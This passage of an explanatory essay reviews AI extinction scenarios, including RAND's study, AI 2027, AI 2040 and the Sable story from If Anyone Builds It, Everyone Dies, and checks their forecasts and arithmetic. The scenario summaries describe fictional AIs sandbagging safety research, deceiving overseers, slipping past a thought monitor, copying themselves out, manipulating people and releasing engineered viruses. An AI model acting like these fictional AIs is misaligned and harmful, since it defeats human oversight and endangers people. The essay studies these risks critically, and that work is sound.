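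The team looked at each route mainly by itself but accepted that a capable attacker might combine them. A disease would not need to be as deadly if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving towns. Survivors of one disaster would also be less able to withstand a later natural one. So the finding that one method would leave survivors is weaker evidence that humanity would survive than it first appears.

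Across the three routes, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps by accident. The fourth is the maintenance problem that Karnofsky's scenario also faces.

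MIRI would dispute the first requirement, because the AI in its argument might kill people incidentally, the way builders destroy crabgrass. RAND's team may well be right that nobody would wipe out humanity with these three methods by accident. But it did not test whether humanity could die as a side effect of something else, as many of the people it was responding to expect.

Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. That is more worrying than the team's starting hypothesis, although the team found gaps in every mechanism it examined, not always the ones that listeners object to. He opposes halting AI development, because the danger is very uncertain and people care about the benefits. He would rather see fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

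### Making a pathogen and spreading it

The usual objection to the first half of the pandemic story is that biology takes practical skill. Someone can know how to do an experiment without being able to do it, and a chatbot can't do the lab work for them. According to a 2025 RAND report cited by The Straits Times, turning an AI's advice into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work.

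Others at RAND are less reassured. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that existing models can guide motivated users through the development of biological weapons. They want better tests that break the work into separate tasks and check how much a model helps with each. Alstott argued that information had historically been the main barrier to such weapons. If so, an AI that supplies the information removes a good part of that barrier. These views are partly compatible, because a user can still fail even with a good AI guide. It is hard for anyone outside a laboratory to tell how often that would happen.

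The study of extinction risk assumes that a misaligned AI would need either human help or capable, widely available robots. An AI that could hire trained biologists would be less limited by a lack of laboratory skill than a lone terrorist would, but it would have to deceive or recruit more people who might recognise what they were making.

The second half of the story is about how the virus spreads. Walsh, a computer scientist, relies on what he calls a rule of biology: viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, because a virus that kills quickly leaves its victims little time to infect anyone else. He adds that even plague would kill far fewer people today, thanks to medicine and sanitation.

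This is a tendency with well-known exceptions. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, and it spread around the world because people carry it for years before they fall ill. Brent and his colleagues would also say that the history of natural disease is a poor guide to what somebody could design. Natural selection favours germs that spread, not germs that kill everybody, so the absence of such a disease from history doesn't show whether one is possible. An engineer who wanted several rare properties in one organism would still face much the same problem as the designer of a diamondoid bacterium.

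Estimates of how deadly a substance is can leave out the problem of delivering it. Broad and Metz repeat a claim that a gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so suitable distribution would mean delivering a dose to each of eight billion people. They also argue that deterrence has stopped hostile states from using such weapons. That would be less reassuring with an AI, because deterrence requires knowing who attacked and being able to threaten something the attacker values.

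### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, answered RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It first objected that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. It argued that by choosing them, RAND's team had tried to predict what a much cleverer mind would do.

Its main objection was that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. The Observatory divides one figure by the other:

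1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

An AI might therefore take control after killing very few people, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that already controlled the world and had no deadline.

The calculation makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for days, so the Dutch were surrendering to much more than one air raid. They also had reason to expect that most of them would live under occupation. An AI would need a substitute for that army, which Karnofsky tried to supply with millions of copies and a headquarters. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. It concedes that all this is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it.

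Several readers were dissatisfied with the reply. One thought it "could have done with a concrete example". Another suggested that the first step should be to name a strategy RAND had missed, and accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone. This reader also thought RAND was probably wrong about drones, which might already be good enough to help spread a disease.

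RAND reasonably answered the question that the public asks, which is how AI would kill everyone. The Observatory is right that this may be the wrong question, because people who have permanently lost control of their future have already suffered the disaster. But the Observatory had complained that RAND left out the most important scenario, and it could give few details of that scenario when readers asked for them.

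### Why nobody publishes the convincing version

Pandemic scenarios may lack detail for a good reason, since one precise enough to convince a virologist could also help somebody carry it out. This is the first of the persuasion paradoxes in Nielsen's notes. It applies much more to disease than to nanotechnology, because biologists already work with dangerous viruses, while nobody can build a nanofactory from a written description, however detailed.

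Nielsen's own example is a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb, and he thinks that filling in even a few of the missing steps would do some harm. He compares this to your boss asking you to make the case for your own dismissal, a task you have good reason to do badly.

Experiments run into the same difficulty, because one that settled the question would have to create the kind of pathogen people fear. The Stanford and Arc Institute researchers chose ΦX174 partly because it can't infect people. That made the work safe to do and publish, but it also means we can learn little from the result about human disease.

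In April 2026 The New York Times reported that chatbots had given people step-by-step information about biological weapons. According to The Straits Times, David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, said one chatbot had explained to him in vivid detail how to carry out an attack. The chatbot's company later added safeguards. Readers have to rely on Relman's judgement about whether the plan would have worked, because a responsible newspaper can't print it for other experts to criticise.

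Silence of this kind changes how much a listener can learn from the lack of a published scenario. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that experts know of a workable route to extinction. If experts who knew of one would publish it nine times out of ten, then finding nothing in print should lower that figure to

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

But if they would keep quiet nineteen times out of twenty, it should fall only to

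0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

The sceptic's argument that nobody has ever described a convincing pathway is therefore weak, at least about disease. But its weakness is not evidence for the believer's view. The figure has stayed near 50% only because the listener started there, and someone who started at 1% should stay near 1%.

Nielsen suggests a way to discuss the danger without explaining how to cause it. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could build a device that destroys the world. The question is about physics and existing technology, so people can consider it without believing anything about AI. They need to ask whether a superintelligence could find such a "recipe for ruin" only if they think one might exist. He thinks this approach avoids the disbelief people naturally feel when an AI is described as a god.

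Nielsen's main example is the ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, which is solid at room temperature and freezes every ocean it touches. He also gives a slightly similar real case. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria began to release oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. He warns that a story can be compelling without being true, but reports that quite a few imaginative scientists find such recipes plausible, while many other people can't conceive of one. A speaker can use the oracle to raise the subject safely, but it also brings the discussion back to misuse, because in Nielsen's question it is the teenager who wants to destroy the world.

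## AI 2027, a dated forecast told as a story

A disease also kills nearly everyone in *AI 2027*, but by then AIs already run the factories and the armies, and hardly anyone would resist them. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* follows an invented American company from mid-2025 to October 2027, mostly month by month, and then tells two endings.

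Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before in a public dispute. Eli Lifland ranked first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the others' material to make it engaging.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". In it he predicted American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing. His group says he also got many things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new scenario as the long-promised sequel.

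The team started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 people. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), an opinion column, calls the result "rigorously researched science fiction".

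### The story and its two endings

At the start, AI assistants can order a burrito but bungle many other tasks. OpenBrain, the invented company, concentrates on AIs that help with AI research so that it can build better AIs faster. By early 2026, its research on algorithms goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI help. It goes four times as fast in March 2027, when 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 top programmers, each working at thirty times human speed, and ten times as fast in June. Overall AI progress in June is only about five times as fast, because better algorithms account for about half of it and the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate.

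Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check it, so Agent-4 learns to appear honest while pursuing other goals. Agent-3, which supervises it, notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been secretly doing that work badly. Someone leaks a memo about this to The New York Times. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival called DeepCent is only two months behind.

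In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories. A year later the AIs negotiate a peace, and both governments agree to replace them with a joint successor, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve their own goals. People live comfortably on a generous basic income. In mid-2030 the successor wants their land, so it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the rest.

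AI 2027 describes the killing in two sentences, totalling 57 words, after covering five years of contracts, memos, budgets and committee meetings. The passage on 2028 alone runs to several hundred words. This order of events addresses several objections to earlier scenarios. Robots can already run the power stations, so the AI survives without people. Drones find the isolated communities that RAND's team expected to outlive a pandemic. A reader who doubts the biological weapons could substitute almost any other method, because the AI already controls the world and nobody can stop it.

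The parts most open to doubt come earlier and sound more ordinary. By the end of 2028, for example, the factories make a million robots a month. If these are humanoid robots, of which the world now makes roughly 10,000 a year, production has to grow by a factor of

12,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,200

which is about ten doublings. To fit them into the two years from now until the end of 2028, production would have to double every ten weeks or so. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect a self-sufficient robot economy to take about a year to double, and explain that it would grow faster at first by buying what it needs from the human economy. That may be true, but it is an extraordinary claim about factories, and a reader can easily pass over it on the way to the biological weapons.

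In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and investigate. Researchers question separate copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another, and shut the model down. They replace it with AIs that reason in plain English, so people can read their thoughts. Humans keep control, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds most of it. This ending was written second, to depict a more hopeful outcome as well, and AI 2027 warns that it is not a recommendation.

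### How the authors made it sound ordinary

Alexander explained the aim of *AI 2027* in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, but it should be the kind in which everything seems "eerily normal given the technologies involved". He wanted *The Martian*, a novel about an astronaut who survives by careful engineering, rather than *Star Wars*. He praised *AI 2027* as a "boring story" in which people gradually hand the economy to AI because it makes economic sense, and thought the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book was too dramatic. Because he was comparing his own team's work with a rival's, his review is good evidence of the team's aim but weak evidence that they achieved it.

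AI 2027 begins by continuing trends that readers can look up. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and the fictional Agent-1 takes 200 times as many. A footnote predicts that the AI assistants of mid-2025 will score 65% on a test of everyday computer tasks, on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%. Boxes between the chapters explain the reasoning and where it gets weaker. One describes the forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it.

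In AI 2027, familiar institutions behave much as they do now. The Defense Department wants OpenBrain's help, but its purchasing rules slow everything down. Congress issues subpoenas. OpenBrain's net approval rating is minus 35%. At each stage someone has an understandable reason to give the AIs more control, usually that a competitor is about to catch up. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario needed a secret headquarters, but OpenBrain's AIs hardly need one because people keep giving them what they want.

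AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also replies directly to people who say only that a superintelligence would find a way. The authors accept the comparison with chess, but write that the project would have lost much of its value if they had stopped there. Writing down each step forced them to be more concrete than people usually are in discussions of AI, and they think they understood the strategic situation better as a result.

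The later chapters are much less like *The Martian*. They include insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, robots that scan the brains of the dead, and rings of satellites around the sun. But most of this comes after the AIs have won, whereas in Yudkowsky's email story the exotic technology is how the AI wins. A reader can reject the drones and still accept most of the argument, but the argument does depend on the claim that AI research will speed up so much that AIs become far better than people at politics and persuasion within months.

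AI 2027 anticipates disbelief and includes it in the plot. In May 2027 most officials and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". By 2028 people laugh at the AI safety community for predicting disasters that haven't happened. This is clever and probably realistic, but it gives doubtful readers no new evidence and places them among the characters who are wrong.

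### Readers and critics

*AI 2027* reached far more people than most writing about AI risk. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of the 80,000 Hours podcast, millions have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that Vance seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about the AI race with China. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, but added that nobody has a crystal ball.

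Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience and well-known critic of the AI industry, called AI 2027 a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. Replacing nanobots with procurement rules got at least one very senior politician to consider the scenario, but it did not satisfy Marcus, an informed sceptic. That is roughly what one would expect if the earlier scenarios had been both badly communicated and thinly supported, though two readers' reactions aren't enough to settle the matter.

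The most detailed criticism was about the dates. These came partly from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR looks at how long programming tasks take skilled people, and at how long a task can be before AIs usually fail at it. From 2024 that length had been doubling about every four months. After two years at that rate, an AI that could manage one-hour tasks would manage tasks of

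1 hour × 2⁶ = 64 hours

or eight working days. But in the scenario, AIs can do tasks that would take a person years by March 2027. To get there, each doubling has to take less time than the one before.

Such a curve has a strange property. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and every later one takes 10% less time than the last. Then infinitely many doublings fit into

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

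and the curve predicts that AIs will be able to do tasks of any length after three years and four months, whether they start with tasks of one minute or one day. The shape of the curve almost fixes the date by itself, and the present abilities of AI hardly matter.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the forecasting model at length. titotal is the physicist who later criticised Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, says that much of the critique is aimed at the "unjustified weirdness" of this curve. Its author had tried out the group's code independently and set the chance of such growth to about zero.

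Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out. He had already released a new version of the model that addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still applied. The group replied that its model was still the least bad available, and that publishing it let others find its mistakes. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

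A year later the group conceded a good deal of this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows what length of task would mean that AIs can replace programmers, and that disagreement about the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different dates. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI doubled their speed in August 2026, that the extra speed would itself double every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AIs at a speed-up of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

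log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028.

This is easier to follow than the old model, but it depends on a number that is very hard to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 on average. A METR study two months earlier had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The formula gives September 2027 if the starting value is 4 and May 2029 if it is 1.2.

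### The price of putting dates on the story

The group included dates so that people could later check who had been right. The title probably suggested more confidence than the group had. When they published, 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts for AI that could match human researchers, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest over the following decades can call it the most likely year and still expect such AI to arrive later. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website explaining this.

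Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of the story with events:

| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
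| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

Many of the less numerical predictions also came true. As predicted, AI assistants struggled to find users in 2025 while programming tools became popular. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of these predictions were easy, since a few described things that were already true.

Overall, they estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the rapid climb to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December, 32 months after. At 65% of that pace, the two dates become

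21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

or roughly December 2027 and May 2029. So the same story would happen one or two years late.

Even this grade depends on awkward choices, such as which curve to measure against. The length of programming task that AIs could complete was almost exactly on schedule by one of the group's curves, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the group's first published graph, which contained an error.

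News outlets treated the group's later forecasts as a retraction. Around the end of 2025, the group moved its estimate for fully automated programming to about 2030 and for superintelligence to 2034. The Croatian site tportal asked in the headline of *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. Bug, also from Croatia, reported in *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* that Kokotajlo had predicted the destruction of humanity by 2027 and changed his mind. Argentina's Ekko Noticias dated the predicted end of the world to April 2027 in *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team spends that month testing Agent-3, and people die three years later in only one of the two endings.

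The new forecast was about when AI would reach certain abilities, so it gave no date for human extinction. Several of these articles also noted the omission, and Bug mistook it for a sign that the group no longer predicted extinction. Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his group's estimates had been later than 2027 from the beginning. In late January, before any of the important dates had arrived, the AI Futures Project published a post correcting common misunderstandings.

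Slow progress is a good reason to expect the events later, and perhaps to trust the forecasters a little less, but it is hardly evidence about whether a misaligned AI could take control once it existed. Likewise, a correct guess about OpenAI's revenue doesn't show that Agent-4 would deceive its makers or that a committee would let it, though believers may find this harder to accept. The checkable predictions are mostly about money, chips and test scores in the first two years. The takeover comes later, in a period that AI 2027 describes as much less certain.

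The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 because programming tools had improved faster than he expected. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. At that point, the group thought that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

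In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected AIs that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. This returned the forecast to its original date, less than a year after headlines about a postponed apocalypse.

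Not everyone was convinced. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and that Anthropic had removed some of the key findings from the published version. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show AIs handling much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap widened for OpenAI between June and October. He used hardly any Anthropic data because the company had not released comparable figures, so the two sides are partly relying on data from different companies.

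This back-and-forth distracts a listener who wants to know how AI could kill everyone. But unlike in an argument about diamondoid bacteria, people on both sides can name a number that would change their minds, and some of those numbers will be known within months.

### AI 2040, a plan instead of a forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it announced as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes companies in several countries building more capable AI slowly and safely under this deal. The delay gives researchers a decade to work out how to give AIs the goals people intend.

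Unlike *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* attaches its date to a plan for governments rather than a forecast. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, that won't make *AI 2040* a failed prediction, because governments would not have followed the plan. This protects the group from more headlines about a cancelled apocalypse, but it also makes the scenario harder to test. Readers can now more usefully ask whether the plan would work and whether any government would adopt it.

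Even the cautious version is strange, with only 8% of Americans still in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One reader of the announcement, who had asked in every AI course how such things would actually happen, was delighted to finally see a full chain of events. But the reader doubted that politicians would ever accept the plan's view of the world, and thought governments were more likely to take over the AI companies outright. In a forum thread about *AI 2040*, someone else wondered who such scenarios were for, since policymakers would probably find much of this one too "out there" to be persuasive.

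## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, five months after *AI 2027* came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published a takeover scenario with no dates as Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in Part I that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and in Part III they ask governments to ban work on it. The scenario illustrates their argument with the story of Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic.

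### What Sable does

Sable has a lasting memory, so it can learn from experience. It mostly reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. It also gets smarter the more chips it runs on, thanks to a new technique called parallel scaling. Galvanic tests the technique by running Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and giving it hard mathematical problems. At a hundred steps of thought per second on each chip, that comes to

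100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² steps

which Yudkowsky and Soares round down to a trillion. If each step were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to get through them. These details come from AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book at length to explain how a video version departs from it.

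Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, and a smaller AI monitors its thoughts. But during the long run Sable starts to think in terms that the safeguards don't recognise, and it decides in those terms to escape. It then copies itself onto computers that nobody at Galvanic is monitoring. The copies raise money, rent more computing power and recruit human helpers, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. They also hold back rival companies and make sure Galvanic's next AIs serve Sable's purposes.

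Sable could now try to kill everyone with a disease, but because of the maintenance problem, that would destroy it too. It also puts off becoming a full superintelligence because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals, and it needs far more computing power to solve that problem.

Sable releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives people, on average, twelve kinds of cancer a month later. AI researchers are the first targets, according to *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator (Ball, 2025). Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous amounts of computing power to look for them. They also put AIs, with very little supervision, into the jobs that the sick have left. The virus keeps changing, so people keep needing new cures and more AI, and for a while this more or less works.

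Eventually Sable has enough chips to solve its problem, and it becomes a superintelligence. It no longer needs people once it has enough robots and automated factories or invents nanotechnology. It may kill everyone deliberately, or its industry may grow until the waste heat boils the oceans.

Unlike the diseases that RAND's team studied, Sable's virus is meant to make people frightened and dependent, so it doesn't matter if some remote island escapes infection. Sable also doesn't need to hide a headquarters as large as Karnofsky's AIs would, because people build the data centres for it. But the story depends on a very strange virus. Real viruses that cause cancer usually do so in only a minority of the people they infect, and years or decades later. People would also have to keep trusting Sable's cures without finding out where the disease came from.

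### Why the authors told it this way

Yudkowsky had been using nanotechnology as his example for more than fifteen years, so its absence from most of the story is a big change. In the book's supplement on nanotechnology, he and Soares still expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful. But they write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument", because humanity would lose even if no such technology were possible. They therefore left the long analysis out of the book and wrote a story that doesn't assume Sable can build things atom by atom. Sable is a better lower-bound example than diamondoid bacteria because many more readers will accept that a new disease is possible.

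Molecular machines appear in the last chapter of the story, after Sable has effectively won. The chapter also describes using the oceans as coolant and taking hydrogen out of stars. Yudkowsky and Soares call it their best guess about technology near the limits of physics, but say it doesn't really matter how close to those limits a superintelligence could get (*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier calls the phrase "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" a Yudkowsky classic.

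The story was also slowed down to make it more believable. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become a superintelligence almost at once, and the story could have skipped its middle chapter. The piece calls this entirely plausible but says readers would have found it less believable. It gives xAI as an example of real events that are just as hard to believe. The company's chatbot Grok identified itself as Hitler at around the time xAI released a pornographic anime companion and won a contract with the US Department of Defense. The piece says readers probably wouldn't have accepted this in a novel.

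The story starts close to the present for a similar reason. A later start would have required inventing years of extra history, which would have distracted readers and created more chances to be wrong. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources › Part II* gives a short answer to whether the world would be better prepared if it all happened later: "We can hope so."

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depicts Galvanic as more careful than the authors expect real companies to be. Its supplement *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that if Galvanic had taken no precautions, readers might have thought Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. It also argues that the most reckless company matters most, because three responsible companies can't protect anyone from a fourth that goes ahead.

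They also had to decide whether Sable should have rivals. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they argue that a small difference between two systems can have huge effects. Their example is a nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron produces either 0.98 or 1.02 new ones. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a hundred rounds later there are

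1,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 133 or 1,000 × 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7,245

and the gap keeps widening. Their best guess is that AI will cross a similar threshold, and that one company will probably get there first. This is a good explanation of how a threshold works but doesn't show that AI has one. They acknowledge that there may be no such gap, and say that a story with several competing AIs would have been harder to write and full of distracting politics.

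Yudkowsky and Soares are unusually open about having chosen the story's pace and starting date partly to make it feel believable. They think a faster version could easily happen. A reader who finds the story convincing has therefore learned more about their skill as writers than about how likely its events are.

### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the reasoning of the chess analogy to their story. They write in *One Extinction Scenario*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it if many paths lead to the same place. Where they can, they show Sable with several options so that readers don't take the one it chooses as essential.

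Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to write many more stories but lacked the time and space. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies does sketch three other ways the story could begin. A breakthrough in memory or learning might suddenly make AIs much more capable. Progress might instead stall for years, and somebody might find a better algorithm after everyone thinks the hype is over. Or AI might spread slowly through the economy without any breakthrough, while people patched its odd behaviour as it appeared. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs would become able to push humanity aside if they worked together.

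The arithmetic of many routes is quite different from that of a single story with many steps. Suppose a superintelligence has twenty possible ways to defeat humanity, each with only a 3% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Each of the twenty stories has a 3% chance of coming true, but the chance that at least one does is about 46%. Completely refuting one story lowers that only to 44%. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares aren't very troubled when somebody finds a flaw in the Sable story.

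But the routes may not be independent. Suppose that none of them can work unless some premise is true, such as that companies will build an AI able to outwit everyone trying to stop it. If that premise is 30% likely, and each route has a 3% chance once it holds, the figure becomes

0.30 × 0.46 ≈ 14%

Adding more routes doesn't help much. With a hundred of them, the chance would be only 29% given the shared premise, compared with 95% without it. A speaker who keeps naming new weapons may persuade someone who already accepts that such an AI will exist, but should barely move someone who doubts it. The three alternative openings are more useful because they give different accounts of how a dangerous AI might arrive, though they all still assume that AIs could win once they were capable enough.

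Soares, posting as So8res (2022), had already argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* in July 2022 that ruin is "disjunctive", meaning any one of several failures is enough to cause it. He was answering people who thought he was predicting a narrow and unlikely catastrophe. He believed that survival required many things to go right. Researchers would have to notice every deadly problem in time. The leading company would need enough of a lead to solve those problems, and its managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones. Its staff would have to avoid leaking the technology, and governments would have to stay out of the way. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

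Unlike the twenty routes above, which are ways for an AI to win, Soares's alternatives are ways for humanity to fail. He uses the arithmetic of the ten-step story to argue against optimists. If survival has ten requirements, each 80% likely to be met, humanity has only about an 11% chance of meeting them all.

Soares saw the obvious objection, which is that the requirements are correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity will handle AI competently. If it does, each requirement is 95% likely to be met, and if it doesn't, each is 65% likely. The average is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all ten is now

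0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 31%

or almost three times as high. Soares accepts the point. He writes that no list of further problems can push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is simply wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, mainly because governments handled COVID-19 so badly. His confidence therefore depends much more on this one judgement than on the length of his list.

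titotal replied that Soares had left out a premise altogether. The argument takes it as nearly certain that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, but doesn't list this among the things that have to be true. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, since Go doesn't involve any physical experiments. titotal was asking about exactly the kind of contest that does.

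The same dispute came up when the book was published. Raemon (2025) defended the book's central claim in *The title is reasonable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and several AI safety researchers disagreed in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt expected companies to get a huge amount of research out of weaker AIs before anyone could build a superintelligence, so the methods in use by then would be very different. Soares doubted that lots of research by weaker AIs would add up to a solution, that people could tell when it was on the right track, and that the result would work on its first real test. He thought a failure at any one of these points would be enough to defeat the approach.

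He then conceded that if there is one story in which the situation changes for the better, there might be many more, and together they would be a reason for hope. Twenty unlikely ways for things to improve, at 3% each, also give a 46% chance that at least one happens. So counting routes can't settle the matter by itself, because the same method can support optimism.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote in the same thread that the subject was far too uncertain for anyone to be 98% sure of disaster, as he understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be. He thought a probability above 20% was easy to defend and high enough to support many of their conclusions.

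People also disagreed somewhat about what counts as everyone dying. Greenblatt thought an AI takeover would probably kill most people, but guessed it had about a 30% chance of killing every person. Soares uses "death" more broadly, to include an AI replacing humans with creatures that resemble us as dogs resemble wolves, or keeping digital copies of people and selling them to aliens. This broader outcome is easier to predict than literal extinction, but it probably isn't what most people mean when they ask how AI would kill everyone.

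Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. They say such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is fair and would probably teach an optimist something. But a detailed happy story is unlikely for the same reason a detailed sad one is, so failing to write a convincing happy story is only weak evidence that things will go badly.

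### What the reviewers made of it

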